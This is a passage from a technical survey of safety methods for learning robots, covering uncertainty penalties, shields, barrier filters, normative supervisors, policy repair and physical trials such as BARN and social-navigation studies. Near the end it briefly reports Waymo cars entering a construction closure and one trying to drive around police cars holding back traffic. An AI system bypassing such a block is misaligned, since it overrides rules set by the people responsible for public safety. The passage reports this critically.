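|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Penalizing uncertainty increased the collision rate from 26% to 34%. The margins of error overlap, so the increase could be partly chance, but there is no sign of the intended decrease.

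The model's uncertainty was almost unrelated to danger in this arena, with a correlation of 0.108 between uncertainty and the robot's closeness to obstacles. The correlation was slightly negative near moving obstacles. Once the robot had seen an obstacle, the model could predict quite well what would happen close to it, and its predictions were less certain in open areas with little training data. The penalty for uncertainty therefore pushed the robot away from open areas and towards the obstacles.

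A hospital robot could make the same mistake. After a thousand trips past the private ward, its model would predict the robot's motion in the short corridor precisely, including the drift towards the door. Its predictions for a basement corridor it had never used would be uncertain, even if nobody was ever there. If the robot avoided uncertainty, it would choose the route past the ward, even when the model predicted with high confidence that it would disturb someone.

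This is a problem for any safety claim that relies on a robot detecting its own uncertainty, but it doesn't rule out every use of uncertainty. The cautious learners that stay within a budget on every trip assume a higher cost when they have little data, and SPOWL uses the highest cost that any of several networks predicts for the steps of its plan. Both approaches estimate how bad the outcome might be, whereas Wang's uncertainty penalty measures only how much the predictions differ, whether or not any of them involves a collision.

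The success of the distance penalty also needs qualifying, because closeness to an obstacle very nearly defines a collision and was bound to be a good signal. The program also calculates the distances at positions that the world model predicts, assuming that the obstacles don't move, so the penalty still depends on the model. The comparison of penalties counts collisions but not completed trips, although Wang warns that too large a penalty keeps the robot from its goal.

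Wang limits the conclusion to robots that see only part of their surroundings and face sharp boundaries between safe and unsafe. A robot in a busy corridor meets both conditions. In simpler settings, lower prediction error does go with better planning. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the related point that a model may predict plausible observations and still be too imprecise for safe decisions.

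### Plans that fail their own safety test

A learned model can give useful warnings if it predicts the right quantity. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, published in November, trained a network to predict the distance to the nearest violation. At every step of a plan, the planner requires

h(next state) ≥ 0.95 · h(current state)

where h is the predicted distance minus a safety margin. With one metre to spare, the robot may give up at most 5 centimetres in a step, and with 20 centimetres to spare, at most one. It can approach a hazard, but more and more slowly.

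Younger tested this on PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 under a rule that ends the episode at the first violation, which is stricter than the usual budget. The robot learned only from recorded trips, so training caused no new violations. But only 329 of the 3,442 recorded trips for PointGoal2 ran their full length without a violation, and the method needs examples of violations to learn from. If those trips had been recorded in a hospital, patients would already have been exposed to the violations.

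In the main comparison, the planner violated the rule in 21% of episodes. Two planners that rely on random sampling violated it in 25%, a difference that may be due to chance. These rates are high for a hard constraint, but between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations followed a plan that had failed the distance test. A violation followed soon after about 3% of plans that failed the test, compared with 0.04% of plans that passed.

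In most cases, then, the program had a warning, but the robot kept driving because the planner had no fallback. Stopping might have been enough for a slow robot. Safety filters, which replace an unsafe action with a safer one, are designed for this situation.

Requiring more clearance helped only up to a point. On PointGoal1, raising the required clearance from zero to half a metre reduced the failure rate from 57% to 7%, although the robot then got much less done. On PointGoal2, the rate fell from 37% to 13% with a clearance of 10 or 20 centimetres, then rose to 43% at half a metre because the floor was so crowded that the planner often found no plan that kept that distance. Planning also takes 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per step even for short plans, and a person walking towards the robot covers more than half a metre in that time.

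### What the cost of touching hazards leaves out

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't fully include constraints centred on people. The vases and hazard zones can be unsafe to touch, but they can't represent a person's fear or embarrassment. If people took the place of the vases, a robot could pass within a centimetre of someone at full speed, or make them jump out of the way, without incurring any cost.

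The cost also does not reflect how harm is distributed among people, which is true of any limit on total harm. A robot that leans against one person for 25 steps gets the same score as one that bumps into 25 people once each. Designers could add separate costs for close passes or for particular groups, but rules about the order of events are harder to express as costs.

Most results are also averages over episodes, and a method built for a stricter standard may not fit the benchmark. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats each violation as a possible end of the trip, so it has to check separately whether its policies meet Safety-Gymnasium's limit on total cost.

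Researchers choose these limits to suit their experiments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) follows a common practice of setting looser limits for harder tasks so that the results stay informative. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but in a hospital it would allow a robot to hit more patients when the ward is more crowded.

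## Learned policies checked against a model

In Younger's experiments, the program usually found that a plan was unsafe, but the robot drove on because it had no fallback. A safety filter provides a fallback. It is a separate program that runs while the robot learns without a model, checking every action before the motors carry it out and replacing any that could break a rule.

The check needs a model, but only of the part of the world that affects whether the robot follows the rule. To keep a delivery robot out of a private ward, the model must include how the robot moves near the door. It can leave out how long deliveries take, where the medicines go and what reward the robot receives for delivering them.

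### A shield for the disinfection rule

A shield is a safety filter for rules about events, usually written in LTL. For example, a rule might require the robot to disinfect between the isolation room and any other room. The automaton for this rule has three states, "clear", "must disinfect" and "broken". An engineer combines it with an abstract model of the building that lists only the places each action can lead to.

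Suppose a lift near the isolation room carries the robot straight into the nursing station. The program computes the shield backwards from the violations, using combinations of a place and an automaton state. It first marks every combination whose state is "broken". Then it marks any combination in which every available action might lead to a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The lift combined with "must disinfect" gets marked, because the only way out is through the nursing station. The program then blocks every action that might lead from an unmarked combination to a marked one. The robot therefore can't take the lift while it still has to disinfect, even though entering the lift breaks no rule in itself, but it can take the lift when the automaton is in "clear".

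*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) describes two ways to use the result. In pre-shielding, the learner receives a list of safe actions and picks one. In post-shielding, the learner picks freely and the shield corrects the choice if necessary. Either way, the learner's state should include the automaton's state. Otherwise the lift would work on some visits and not on others, with nothing in the learner's state to distinguish them.

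If moves have random results, a strict shield may block every action. Some shields therefore calculate each action's probability of leading to a violation and block only actions above a threshold. Such a threshold is a poor substitute for a budget. In the hospital with two corridors, a limit of 5% per decision would block the short corridor on every trip, so the average trip would take 10 steps instead of the 8 that the budget allows. A limit of 10% would let the robot use the short corridor every time and intrude twice as often as the budget allows. Small risks also add up over many decisions, so twenty independent decisions with a 1% risk each give an 18% chance of at least one violation.

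### A barrier between robot and person

For a robot that moves continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function b of the state that is zero or positive wherever the robot is safe and negative elsewhere. Schoellig and colleagues give the condition for robots that act in discrete time steps. In its simplest form, it is

b(next state) − b(current state) ≥ −α · b(current state)

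where α is a number between 0 and 1. The robot may use up at most a fraction α of its remaining margin in one step. Younger's distance test has the same form, with α = 0.05.

The filter takes the command u₀ that the learned policy proposes and finds the command u that

minimises ‖u − u₀‖² subject to the barrier condition

If u₀ already meets the condition, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter changes it as little as possible.

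Suppose a robot drives straight towards someone who is standing still, and must stay at least 1 metre away. Then b is the distance minus 1. The robot chooses a speed v every half second, so it covers 0.5v metres per step. With α = 0.2, the condition becomes 0.5v ≤ 0.2b, or v ≤ 0.4b:

| Distance to the person | Margin b | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 2.5 m | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m | 0.4 m/s |
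| 1.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

If the learned policy always proposes 1 m/s, the filter does nothing until the robot is 3.5 metres from a pedestrian and then slows it gradually, so the filter also acts as a rule for slowing down near pedestrians. At least 80% of the margin b remains after each step, so after k steps b is at least 0.8ᵏ times its starting value and can't become negative.

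This robot can stop instantly, which real robots can't. Schoellig and colleagues point out that a state can satisfy a constraint even when a later violation is unavoidable. A robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs one metre to stop from 1 m/s. At that speed and 1.5 metres from the person, it still obeys the rule but can no longer avoid breaking it. The engineer therefore has to subtract the stopping distance from b.

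If the person may also walk towards the robot at up to 0.5 m/s, the gap can shrink by another 0.25 metres per step, and the condition becomes v ≤ 0.4b − 0.5. At a distance of 2 metres the highest permitted speed is −0.1 m/s, so the robot must back away. If a wall blocks its way, no command satisfies the condition. The function b then isn't a valid barrier function, because a valid one leaves at least one permitted command in every safe state.

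A common remedy is a soft constraint, which permits violations but penalizes them heavily. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems with a large enough linear penalty, violations occur only when the hard constraint cannot be met. The robot against the wall would then stand still, which is its best available action.

Valid barrier functions are hard to find for complicated robots, and they usually cover only part of the safe region, which makes the filter overcautious. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from all violations much as the shield does, finds nearly the whole safe region, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A predictive safety filter avoids computing the region. It allows an action only if it finds a backup plan that would bring the robot from the resulting state to a known safe one, such as standing still in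 an alcove. This search requires more computation while the robot is moving.

### What the proof covers

A strict filter can guarantee that the robot never breaks the rule, whatever action the learner selects. This requires that the robot start in a safe state, that every action go through the filter, that the model include every outcome that matters to the rule, and that the sensors report the relevant part of the state correctly. The guarantee covers even the random moves of the first trip, which no guarantee for plain Q-learning does. It doesn't ensure that the robot will reach its goal, since a robot that never leaves the pharmacy also satisfies it.

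Planning also fails when its model is wrong, but a filter's model is smaller, so an engineer has fewer chances to make a mistake in it. The effect of an error depends on which quantity is wrong. In the example with the standing person, if the floor is so slippery that the robot travels twice as far as commanded, it uses up 40% of its margin per step instead of 20% and still stays more than a metre away. An error in the measured distance is more serious. If the sensor reads 30 centimetres too long, the robot can come within 70 centimetres of the person without the filter detecting a violation.

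A wider margin can cover a measurement error of known size, but not a person the detector misses altogether, because the filter then has no constraint to enforce. If the detector misses children more often than adults, as Brandão and colleagues report of pedestrian detectors, the filter will protect children less well, even though its proof is the same for both.

### Learning with and without a filter

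Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate a barrier filter on a cart that has to swing a pole upright and balance it. They trained two deep Q-networks, one with the filter and one without, to choose between pushing the cart left, pushing it right and leaving it alone. The filter kept the cart between positions −1 and 2.4 throughout training, and the network trained with it achieved high scores after fewer interactions than the unfiltered one.

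Part of the reason may be that an episode ends when the cart runs off its track, so a learner that stays on the track gets more useful practice. A hospital robot might benefit in the same way if its trips would otherwise end in collisions. The benefit is less likely where the forbidden action, such as a shortcut through a ward, would earn the robot more reward. The cart is also a textbook system with well-known equations of motion, which makes the filter unusually easy to build.

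A policy trained with a shield that blocks forbidden moves may be unsafe without it. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) trained agents with such a shield on 24 random 12-by-12 grids. Collecting coins earned a reward, but the agents were supposed to avoid them with a probability above 0.75. When the agents updated their policies only to increase reward, their average probability of obeying this rule without the shield fell below 0.2.

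The shield had blocked the moves without making them unattractive, so the learned policy still favoured coins. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tested a method that corrects the policy itself during training. They suggest the shield could then be removed, which would save computation. However, the average probability of obeying the rule levelled off below the required 0.75, so this evidence supports keeping the shield.

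### Barriers learned from collisions

A barrier filter normally uses the robot's equations of motion to predict how b will change. Sang, Abdelgawad and Tron (2026), in *Composable Model-Free RL for Navigation with Input-Affine Systems*, replace the equations with something the robot has learned. For each type of obstacle, a simulated robot practises reaching the obstacle with as little effort as possible. It learns a value V, which is zero on contact and measures the cost of getting there from elsewhere, and the best command u* for getting there. When the robot later has to avoid the obstacle, V serves as the barrier function. The condition in continuous time is

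dV/dt + c · V ≥ 0

where the constant c determines how quickly the robot may use up its margin.

Calculating dV/dt would ordinarily require the equations of motion. Sang and colleagues consider robots whose commands affect their motion linearly, with an effort cost of half the squared command. They prove that in this case

dV/dt = ½‖u*‖² − u* · u + λV

where u is the command under consideration and λ is the discount rate. Everything on the right is either learned or known. The filter limits how far the robot may move in the direction that would lead to contact, and each additional obstacle adds one more constraint. The robot can therefore handle arrangements of obstacles that it never met in training.

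In a simulated street with two-way traffic, the robot waited for cars to pass and crossed between them without further training. The street scenes are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often the method fails.

The formal guarantee also applies only to the learned model. If V is too high near a real car, the filter can let the robot drive into it. For a moving car, the learned zone of contact extended beyond the car's real edges. That error is on the safe side, but nothing ensures that all errors will be. Sang and colleagues leave the effect of such errors to future work. They also train a separate value function for each shape and pattern of motion, and a pedestrian who suddenly turns around may not match any of them.

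The training would be unacceptable with real people as obstacles. In the examples, the robot spent 20,000 practice rounds per obstacle trying to make contact with it. Training in a simulator is harmless, but the filter then depends on how accurately the simulator represents moving obstacles.

### Duties that begin with a violation

The filters so far have had to prevent violations, but ethical rules often also specify what to do after one. Suppose the hospital's robot must stay out of the private ward, but must switch off its camera if it does get in. The camera rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that takes effect when another duty is broken. A well-known puzzle in deontic logic has the same structure: one ought not to murder, but if one does, one ought to do it gently.

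An engineer could try to write the hospital's rule in LTL in two ways:

full compliance: always (not in ward)

weak compliance: always (in ward → camera off)

Under full compliance, the robot fails irreversibly as soon as it drifts into the ward, so it has no reason to switch off its camera once inside. Adding the weaker formula doesn't help, because every trip that satisfies the stronger formula also satisfies the weaker one. Under weak compliance alone, the robot may use the ward as a shortcut on every trip as long as its camera is off. Neufeld proves both results for pairs of duties that don't interact with other norms.

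An LTL formula can't express that one failed trip is better than another, the same difficulty as with conflicting rules. A simple shield is also limited in this way, because once its automaton reaches "broken", it has no basis for preferring one action to another.

Neufeld illustrates this in a grid world like the one used for restraining bolts. The agent is a merchant who can't leave home without crossing a dangerous area, and who must also negotiate if bandits attack. Under full compliance the merchant never leaves, and under weak compliance the best route goes through a second dangerous area that the merchant could have avoided.

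One solution is to rank or weight violations. Neufeld later worked on restraining bolts, which rank norms. Neufeld writes that the weighted norms of Kasenberg and Scheutz don't accommodate contrary-to-duty obligations, but weighted norms seem to work in the hospital example. With separate penalties for being in the ward and for having the camera on there, the robot would stay out if it could and switch off the camera if it couldn't. More complicated sets of norms, with exceptions and duties that depend on other duties, would be harder to write this way.

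### The normative supervisor

Neufeld's solution is the normative supervisor, a program that reasons about norms while the agent acts. It uses a defeasible deontic logic, in which a stronger rule can override a weaker one. This suits traffic law, for example, where a driver must not proceed at a red light but may be allowed to turn right when it is safe.

At each step, the supervisor translates what the agent observes into facts, such as "in ward". It combines these facts with the norms and with definitions of what counts as what. In the merchant's world, for example, unloading goods during an attack counts as negotiating. In the more thorough of Neufeld's two versions, a theorem prover then tests each available action by assuming that the agent takes it and deriving what is obligatory and what is true. If something is obligatory but the prover can't derive that it is true, the action causes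 a violation. The supervisor removes these actions, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest learned value.

If no compliant action remains, the supervisor chooses the actions with the fewest violations. Under this "lesser evil" rule, the merchant behaves correctly. He crosses the dangerous area that he can't avoid, hands over his goods when attacked, and later takes the safe path. But the rule counts all violations equally, so breaking one rule against injury would count as better than breaking two rules of courtesy. Designers can correct this by adding norms so that the worse act counts as more than one violation.

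Neufeld tested a faster version of the supervisor on agents that had learned to play Pac-Man, a maze game in which eating ghosts earns points. A "vegan" rule forbade eating them. In a small maze, the supervised agent ate no ghosts in 1,000 games, but its win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6% and its average score fell from 442 to 25. The supervisor blocked every move that might lead to eating a ghost, and the small maze offered few others. In the full-sized maze, two supervised agents won about 91% of their games and ate an average of 0.02 and 0.043 ghosts per game.

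Every violation in the full-sized maze happened when the agent had no permitted move left, usually because it was trapped between two ghosts. The supervisor doesn't prevent such traps because it checks only the next action. A shield with a transition model could steer the agent away several moves earlier if the model predicted the ghosts' movements well enough.

Neufeld instead added a rule against entering places where a trap was likely. This builds some foresight into the norms by hand, but somebody has to think of each trap beforehand, and one was easy to overlook. In an early test in which only blue ghosts were forbidden, the agent and a blue ghost moved onto the same square just as the agent picked up a pellet that makes ghosts edible. The agent ate the ghost, but the supervisor recorded no violation because it had approved the move before the ghost became edible. A hospital robot could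 do something similar if it checked that a room was empty and a patient walked in as the robot entered.

When the supervisor detects a violation, it saves the facts and the available actions so that engineers can reconstruct why it happened. The reasoning was usually fast enough for a robot. The theorem prover rarely had more than 50 rules to process, and it took about 1 millisecond on average and at most 97. In the rare cases where no permitted action remained, evaluating the forbidden ones took about 46 milliseconds on average and up to 114.

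### Checking and repairing a finished policy

A designer can also check a policy before the robot uses it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas present a method for checking obligations that include a minimum probability, such as "avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75". Their program takes a transition model, computes the policy with the highest reward and deletes every action that this policy doesn't use. This leaves a system without choices, and the model checker Storm calculates the probability that it obeys the rule.

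Their logic defines an agent's obligations as whatever its optimal policies guarantee. Taken literally, this means that a drone that earns the most reward by flying over a playground has no obligation to avoid it. In practice, the designers decide what the drone ought to do, and the program checks whether the reward leads to that behaviour. Makarova and Abbas suggest thinking of the obligation as coming from a second, unwritten reward, but acknowledge that defining this reward might require stating the obligation in logic first.

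If the policy fails the check, a second program repairs it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested this on a small grid where a drone carries hazardous medical material to a hospital in high wind, and each move succeeds with probability 0.7. The fastest policy has an expected reward of 142 but almost always crosses a playground. The repair program calculates how a small change in each action probability would affect the reward and the chance of avoiding the playground. When that chance is below 0.75, the program changes the policy to raise it. Otherwise, it raises the reward. The repaired policy earned almost 120 and avoided the playground about 75% of the time. Because the chance of avoiding the playground oscillates around the threshold during repair, a designer has to check the final policy again before using it.

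Simply blending the fastest policy with the safest one worked less well. No blend that met the threshold earned more reward than the safest policy, probably because the drone kept switching between routes in mid-flight. Blending works in the hospital because the robot chooses its route only once, at the junction.

A policy may also need memory. In another version, the drone could cross the playground if it had its cargo inspected at a checkpoint. The best policy that visited the checkpoint earned less than 40, because a policy based only on position can't switch to the fast route after the inspection. Adding an automaton's state to the policy's input would solve this.

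Makarova and Abbas aim to keep the obligation satisfied while searching for a better policy. Their algorithm changes one state's action at a time and accepts only actions that meet the required probability from that state. It can get stuck at a policy that no single change improves. Adding random changes helped on a grid with six states, but for one of the rules, even the best setting found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

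Their proof that every intermediate policy obeys the rule also appears to have a gap. Suppose a robot must have at least a 40% chance of reaching a disinfection point. Half of its trips pass through a hall from which it succeeds 90% of the time, and the other half always fail, so its overall chance is 45%. In the hall, the algorithm may switch to a more rewarding action that succeeds only 40% of the time, because that still meets the requirement there. The overall chance then drops to 20%, below the required 40%.

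Both repair methods need the transition probabilities, even if the original policy came from model-free learning, whereas a strict shield needs only the possible outcomes of each action. Checking a policy without repairing it is feasible for fairly large models. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked each obligation on a 50,000-state cart-and-pole model in 20 to 25 seconds. They had built the model from recordings of a randomly controlled cart, so the check can't reveal a violation that depends on something the recordings missed.

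## Tests on physical robots and records from public use

A physical robot acts on measured positions, and the people around it keep moving while it computes. In an early test of ethical planning under these conditions, the robot had access to a simulator that ran while it drove.

### A robot that simulates before it acts

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, put two small wheeled robots in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot, H, stood in for a person. It drove straight towards the hole, which it couldn't detect, though it could avoid obstacles. The other, A, had its own goal on the far side and had access to the hole's location.

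Every half second, A's simulator tried about 30 possible moves and predicted where both robots would be over the next 10 seconds. The program then rated the danger to each, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. In a worked example, a human takes the place of H. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move that is least dangerous for the person. In the example, the robot turns right and bumps into the person at low speed, which rates 4 for both, because any other move lets the person fall in, which rates 10.

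This is planning with a known model, because the engineers had programmed the arena and the hole into the simulator. The simulator runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and, as Winfield explained on Robohub, only rules actions out, much like a safety filter.

When A was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route in every run and drove into H's path. H's obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole, and A went on to its goal. The rescue depended on H turning away, and a person might instead step round the robot and carry on towards the hole.

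Winfield and colleagues then added a second robot in danger, at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, according to Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), robot A saved one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had enough time to save one even in the runs where it saved neither.

A failed because its planner started afresh every half second. Saving either robot scored about the same, so tiny differences in position decided which one A drove towards, and half a second later the other could score slightly better. The scores included no penalty for switching. A could travel at most 10 centimetres per second and the robots in danger travelled at 7, so if A changed direction many times, it would be too late to save either. It did better when noise made the simulator detect one danger first, because A then had a head start on that rescue.

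To fix this, the planner needed a rule for breaking ties rather than a more accurate model. Winfield and colleagues left such a rule out on purpose, partly because they thought ethicists should choose it. But a rule like "finish the rescue you have started" favours neither robot in advance, and it would probably have saved at least one robot in most runs. A model-free learner might also discover that switching between rescues earns no reward, but only after many failed rescues.

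*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) built an executable version of this decision procedure and used model checking to verify that it follows the intended principles. The result depends on how well the simulator predicts outcomes. The rule language also can't express some sensible exceptions, such as letting the robot move slightly too close to a person to avoid being destroyed.

A's simulator needed more computing power than the robot had, so it ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) built a small model checker into the code of a low-powered robot so that it could plan several moves ahead in real time. An earlier system that used a standard model checker and a simulated car had a delay of about 3 seconds. The newer planner only gets the robot past nearby obstacles and assumes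 they stay still.

### The BARN Challenge

The Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge is a yearly contest in getting through a tight obstacle course without touching anything. Teams may use classical planners, machine learning or both. They first compete in simulation, and the best are invited to drive a real robot between cardboard boxes with a few centimetres to spare. Xiao, Xu and colleagues, in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, give these results for the latest contest, held in Vienna in June 2026:

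| Team | Simulation score (maximum 0.5) | Physical successes | Time compared with a human driving by remote control |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 0.4975 | 7 of 9 | 5.1 times |
| EW-Glab | 0.4880 | 5 of 9 | 2.9 times |
| Team Robo | 0.4515 | 3 of 9 | 2.6 times |
| UFAM + INDT | 0.4814 | 0 of 9 | – |

In simulation, a run scores zero if the robot hits something or doesn't arrive, and at most 0.5 if it succeeds. IN2BOT's average of 0.4975 therefore means at least 99.5% of its runs succeeded. By the same reasoning, UFAM + INDT succeeded in at least 96% of its simulated runs, but it completed none of its physical runs. Another team, which placed third in simulation, withdrew because it couldn't get its software working on the real robots.

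On each of the three physical courses, every team had one untuned run and then five timed runs, of which the best three counted. Only one of the 12 untuned runs succeeded. In total, the four teams completed 17 of 72 runs.

Part of the gap comes from the courses, which were longer and tighter than in earlier years. Wireless interference also affected the results. EW-Glab couldn't connect to its robot for most of its time on the third course and completed no runs there. IN2BOT had no interruptions on that course and completed three runs. Both teams completed seven runs in total, so the contest doesn't clearly show which planner was better.

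Simulation scores also predicted physical performance poorly in 2025. Xiao and colleagues report that the winner of that year's physical tests, which succeeded 7 times out of 9, had placed seventh in simulation with a score of 0.3558. The runner-up in simulation scored 0.4873 but succeeded 3 times out of 9 in the physical tests.

IN2BOT's planner finds a route with A* and then looks for gaps in the laser scan. It chooses a heading based on how well the heading points towards the route, how much clearance it leaves and how close it is to the previous heading. The last criterion discourages the kind of switching that made Winfield's robot fail. Fuzzy logic sets the speed by applying rules such as "slow down when an obstacle is near" by degrees. A final layer stops the robot from moving forward if anything enters a zone in front of it.

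EW-Glab also starts from an A* route, then optimises the path while pulling it towards open space. Team Robo uses model predictive control, with equations for the robot's motion over the next two seconds.

In 2026, for the second year running, every team in the physical final used classical methods without machine learning. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the methods being robust and easy for engineers to understand, check and tune. Tuning helps in this contest because teams have 20 to 25 minutes to adjust their software on each course.

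Of the six reference systems the organisers provide, the two fully learned ones scored higher in simulation than the standard classical planners. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2024) noted new machine-learning approaches among that year's entries. No finalist chose to use a learned system in the last two physical finals, so those results don't show how one would have performed.

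Slow training may also be less of a problem than it was. *FlashNav* (2026) trained policies for four kinds of robot in 30 to 50 seconds each, and every robot then reached its goal in five out of five runs through a cluttered indoor scene. Those scenes probably gave the robots more room than BARN's boxes do, and 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

The Earth Rover Challenge website lists a best AI score of 23.78 on outdoor routes in 2025, compared with 30.0 for human drivers. In 2024, the best AI score was 15.4, compared with 42.0 for human drivers.

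None of these results measures courtesy. The obstacles on BARN's main courses are all boxes. In 2025 the organisers added small moving robots at the end of each course but did not penalise collisions with them. They dropped the moving robots in 2026 for logistical reasons, and they plan to use only static obstacles in future contests because few teams prepare for moving ones.

### Trials among pedestrians

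Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, compared a planner, a learned policy and a combination of the two on physical robots. They used a wheeled robot at one university and a four-legged one at another. In each of three situations, ten people met the robot 15 times, five times per method, and answered questions about its behaviour after each run. Their average ratings, where higher is better, were:

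| Robot and situation | Planner | Learned policy | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled, meeting head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Wheeled, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Wheeled, narrow doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Legged, meeting head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Legged, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Legged, narrow doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

Neither the planner nor the learned policy was consistently better, but they failed in different ways. The planner steered the wheeled robot very close to the person when they met head-on. In most of its runs on that robot, the learned policy failed to reach the goal or came so close to a collision that the experimenters had to take over. A hospital could perhaps tolerate a robot that sometimes passes too close to people, but it couldn't have someone ready to take over on every delivery.

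The combination uses the planner by default and switches to the learned policy when a classifier predicts that the planner would behave badly. It switches back to the planner if the robot gets too close to an obstacle. People rated this method best, or within 0.2 points of the best, in all six cases.

The trial is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning because the learned policy, though it needed no transition model, imitated 8.7 hours of human driving instead of learning by trial and error. The planner was also at a disadvantage because it had no rule about people and treated them as obstacles, as Dijkstra's algorithm did in the comparison with the emergency-department robot.

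A trial published in November 2026 gave planners such a rule. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of classical and predictive controllers in eight kinds of encounter, repeating each combination five times, for 320 physical runs. Thirty participants walked with the robot and rated its behaviour without knowing which version was controlling it.

Two versions stood out. The most notable for reliability added a cost for the space in front of each person to the dynamic window approach, a classical planner that tries out many short motions and scores them. The one with the best balance between robustness, efficiency and social acceptance combined a more recent predictive planner with a cost based on the social force model, which treats people's wish to keep their distance as a repelling force.

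Trepella and colleagues had meant to include reinforcement learning, but most of the policies trained with social costs adapted so poorly to the real world that they usually failed to navigate. A popular published policy made one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer, while the other methods made 20 per second. At its top speed of 0.6 metres per second, the robot would travel 1.2 metres between decisions, enough to go from the outer edge of someone's personal space, as the study defines it, to contact.

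A faster computer would solve the second problem but not the first. The planners also had more accurate position data than a hospital robot would have, because ten motion-capture cameras located everyone to within millimetres. The trial therefore doesn't show how well the planners work when a sensor misses somebody.

Learning from real encounters can improve a policy. *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* (2026) trained a physical robot for 100 episodes among virtual and physical pedestrians. Before training, the robot collided with a pedestrian when it tried to cross in front of them. Afterwards it waited for them to pass, which made its trips longer. A hospital would want this behaviour, but the robot needed practice around people to learn it, whereas a planner could have followed a rule to wait from its first trip.

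Several other physical tests show that a method can work, but not that it is better or reliably safe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a learned safety filter in ten trials in which pedestrians deliberately crossed the robot's path. The robot avoided them every time, but ten successes are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) shows a learned policy completing a run through an exhibition venue and states that the run doesn't establish statistical superiority.

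In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026), a pavement robot trained by imitation reached 90% of its goals and avoided pedestrians in 76% of encounters, compared with 29% for the best rival method. But it still failed to avoid pedestrians in about a quarter of encounters, so it is far from ready to drive without supervision.

### Comfort as a separate measure

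Collision counts miss part of what people experience. During one test in *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022), a robot touched a participant's foot. An observer would hardly have noticed the contact, but the participant's ratings were clearly negative.

An observer's position also affects how disturbing a robot seems. In *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), 24 people watched the same robot paths in virtual reality, from above and from the positions of two pedestrians. They found the robot significantly more disturbing from the nearer pedestrian's position than from above. Researchers who judge a path on a map may therefore approve one that nearby pedestrians dislike.

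That study included one path from a policy trained by reinforcement learning and another from the dynamic window approach. From the nearer position, people rated the learned path as more sociable, at 3.50 against 3.15 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of how disturbing the two paths were did not differ significantly. Both paths passed at 0.95 metres, but the learned one changed lanes earlier. When the robot also nodded to the participant, the learned path's sociability rating rose to 4.48. The nod raised the rating nearly three times as much as the choice of path did, and a robot controlled by a planner could also nod.

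*Look Further* (2026) tested a delivery robot in a residential setting with 42 participants. Detecting people from further away improved participants' impressions of the robot in head-on meetings, but not at blind corners, where a longer range doesn't let it see around the wall.

Human control may be a useful standard for comfort. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, tested two planners based on social forces. Pedestrians preferred the one that accounted for the time to a possible collision, although it was slower. They were even more comfortable when a person drove the robot by remote control, probably because it moved more smoothly. The paper also compares its planners with a learned method, but the figures for that method come from an earlier study, so differences between the experiments could explain the result.

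Learning can also adjust a planner instead of replacing it. In *Learning to Tune Like an Expert* (2025), pedestrians and users felt safer with a planner whose settings came from a model trained on experts' choices than with one tuned by reinforcement learning. Both robots used a planner to choose their motions, so the study compared two ways of tuning a planner.

### Cars and delivery robots in public

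Waymo's driverless cars have produced far more data than any of these trials. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Fortune also reports that on 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued to operate on city streets. Carscoops, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), reports two recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

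The crash rate does not capture failures like the freeway incidents, because a car that drives around a police block without hitting anybody breaks an important rule but adds nothing to the injury statistics.

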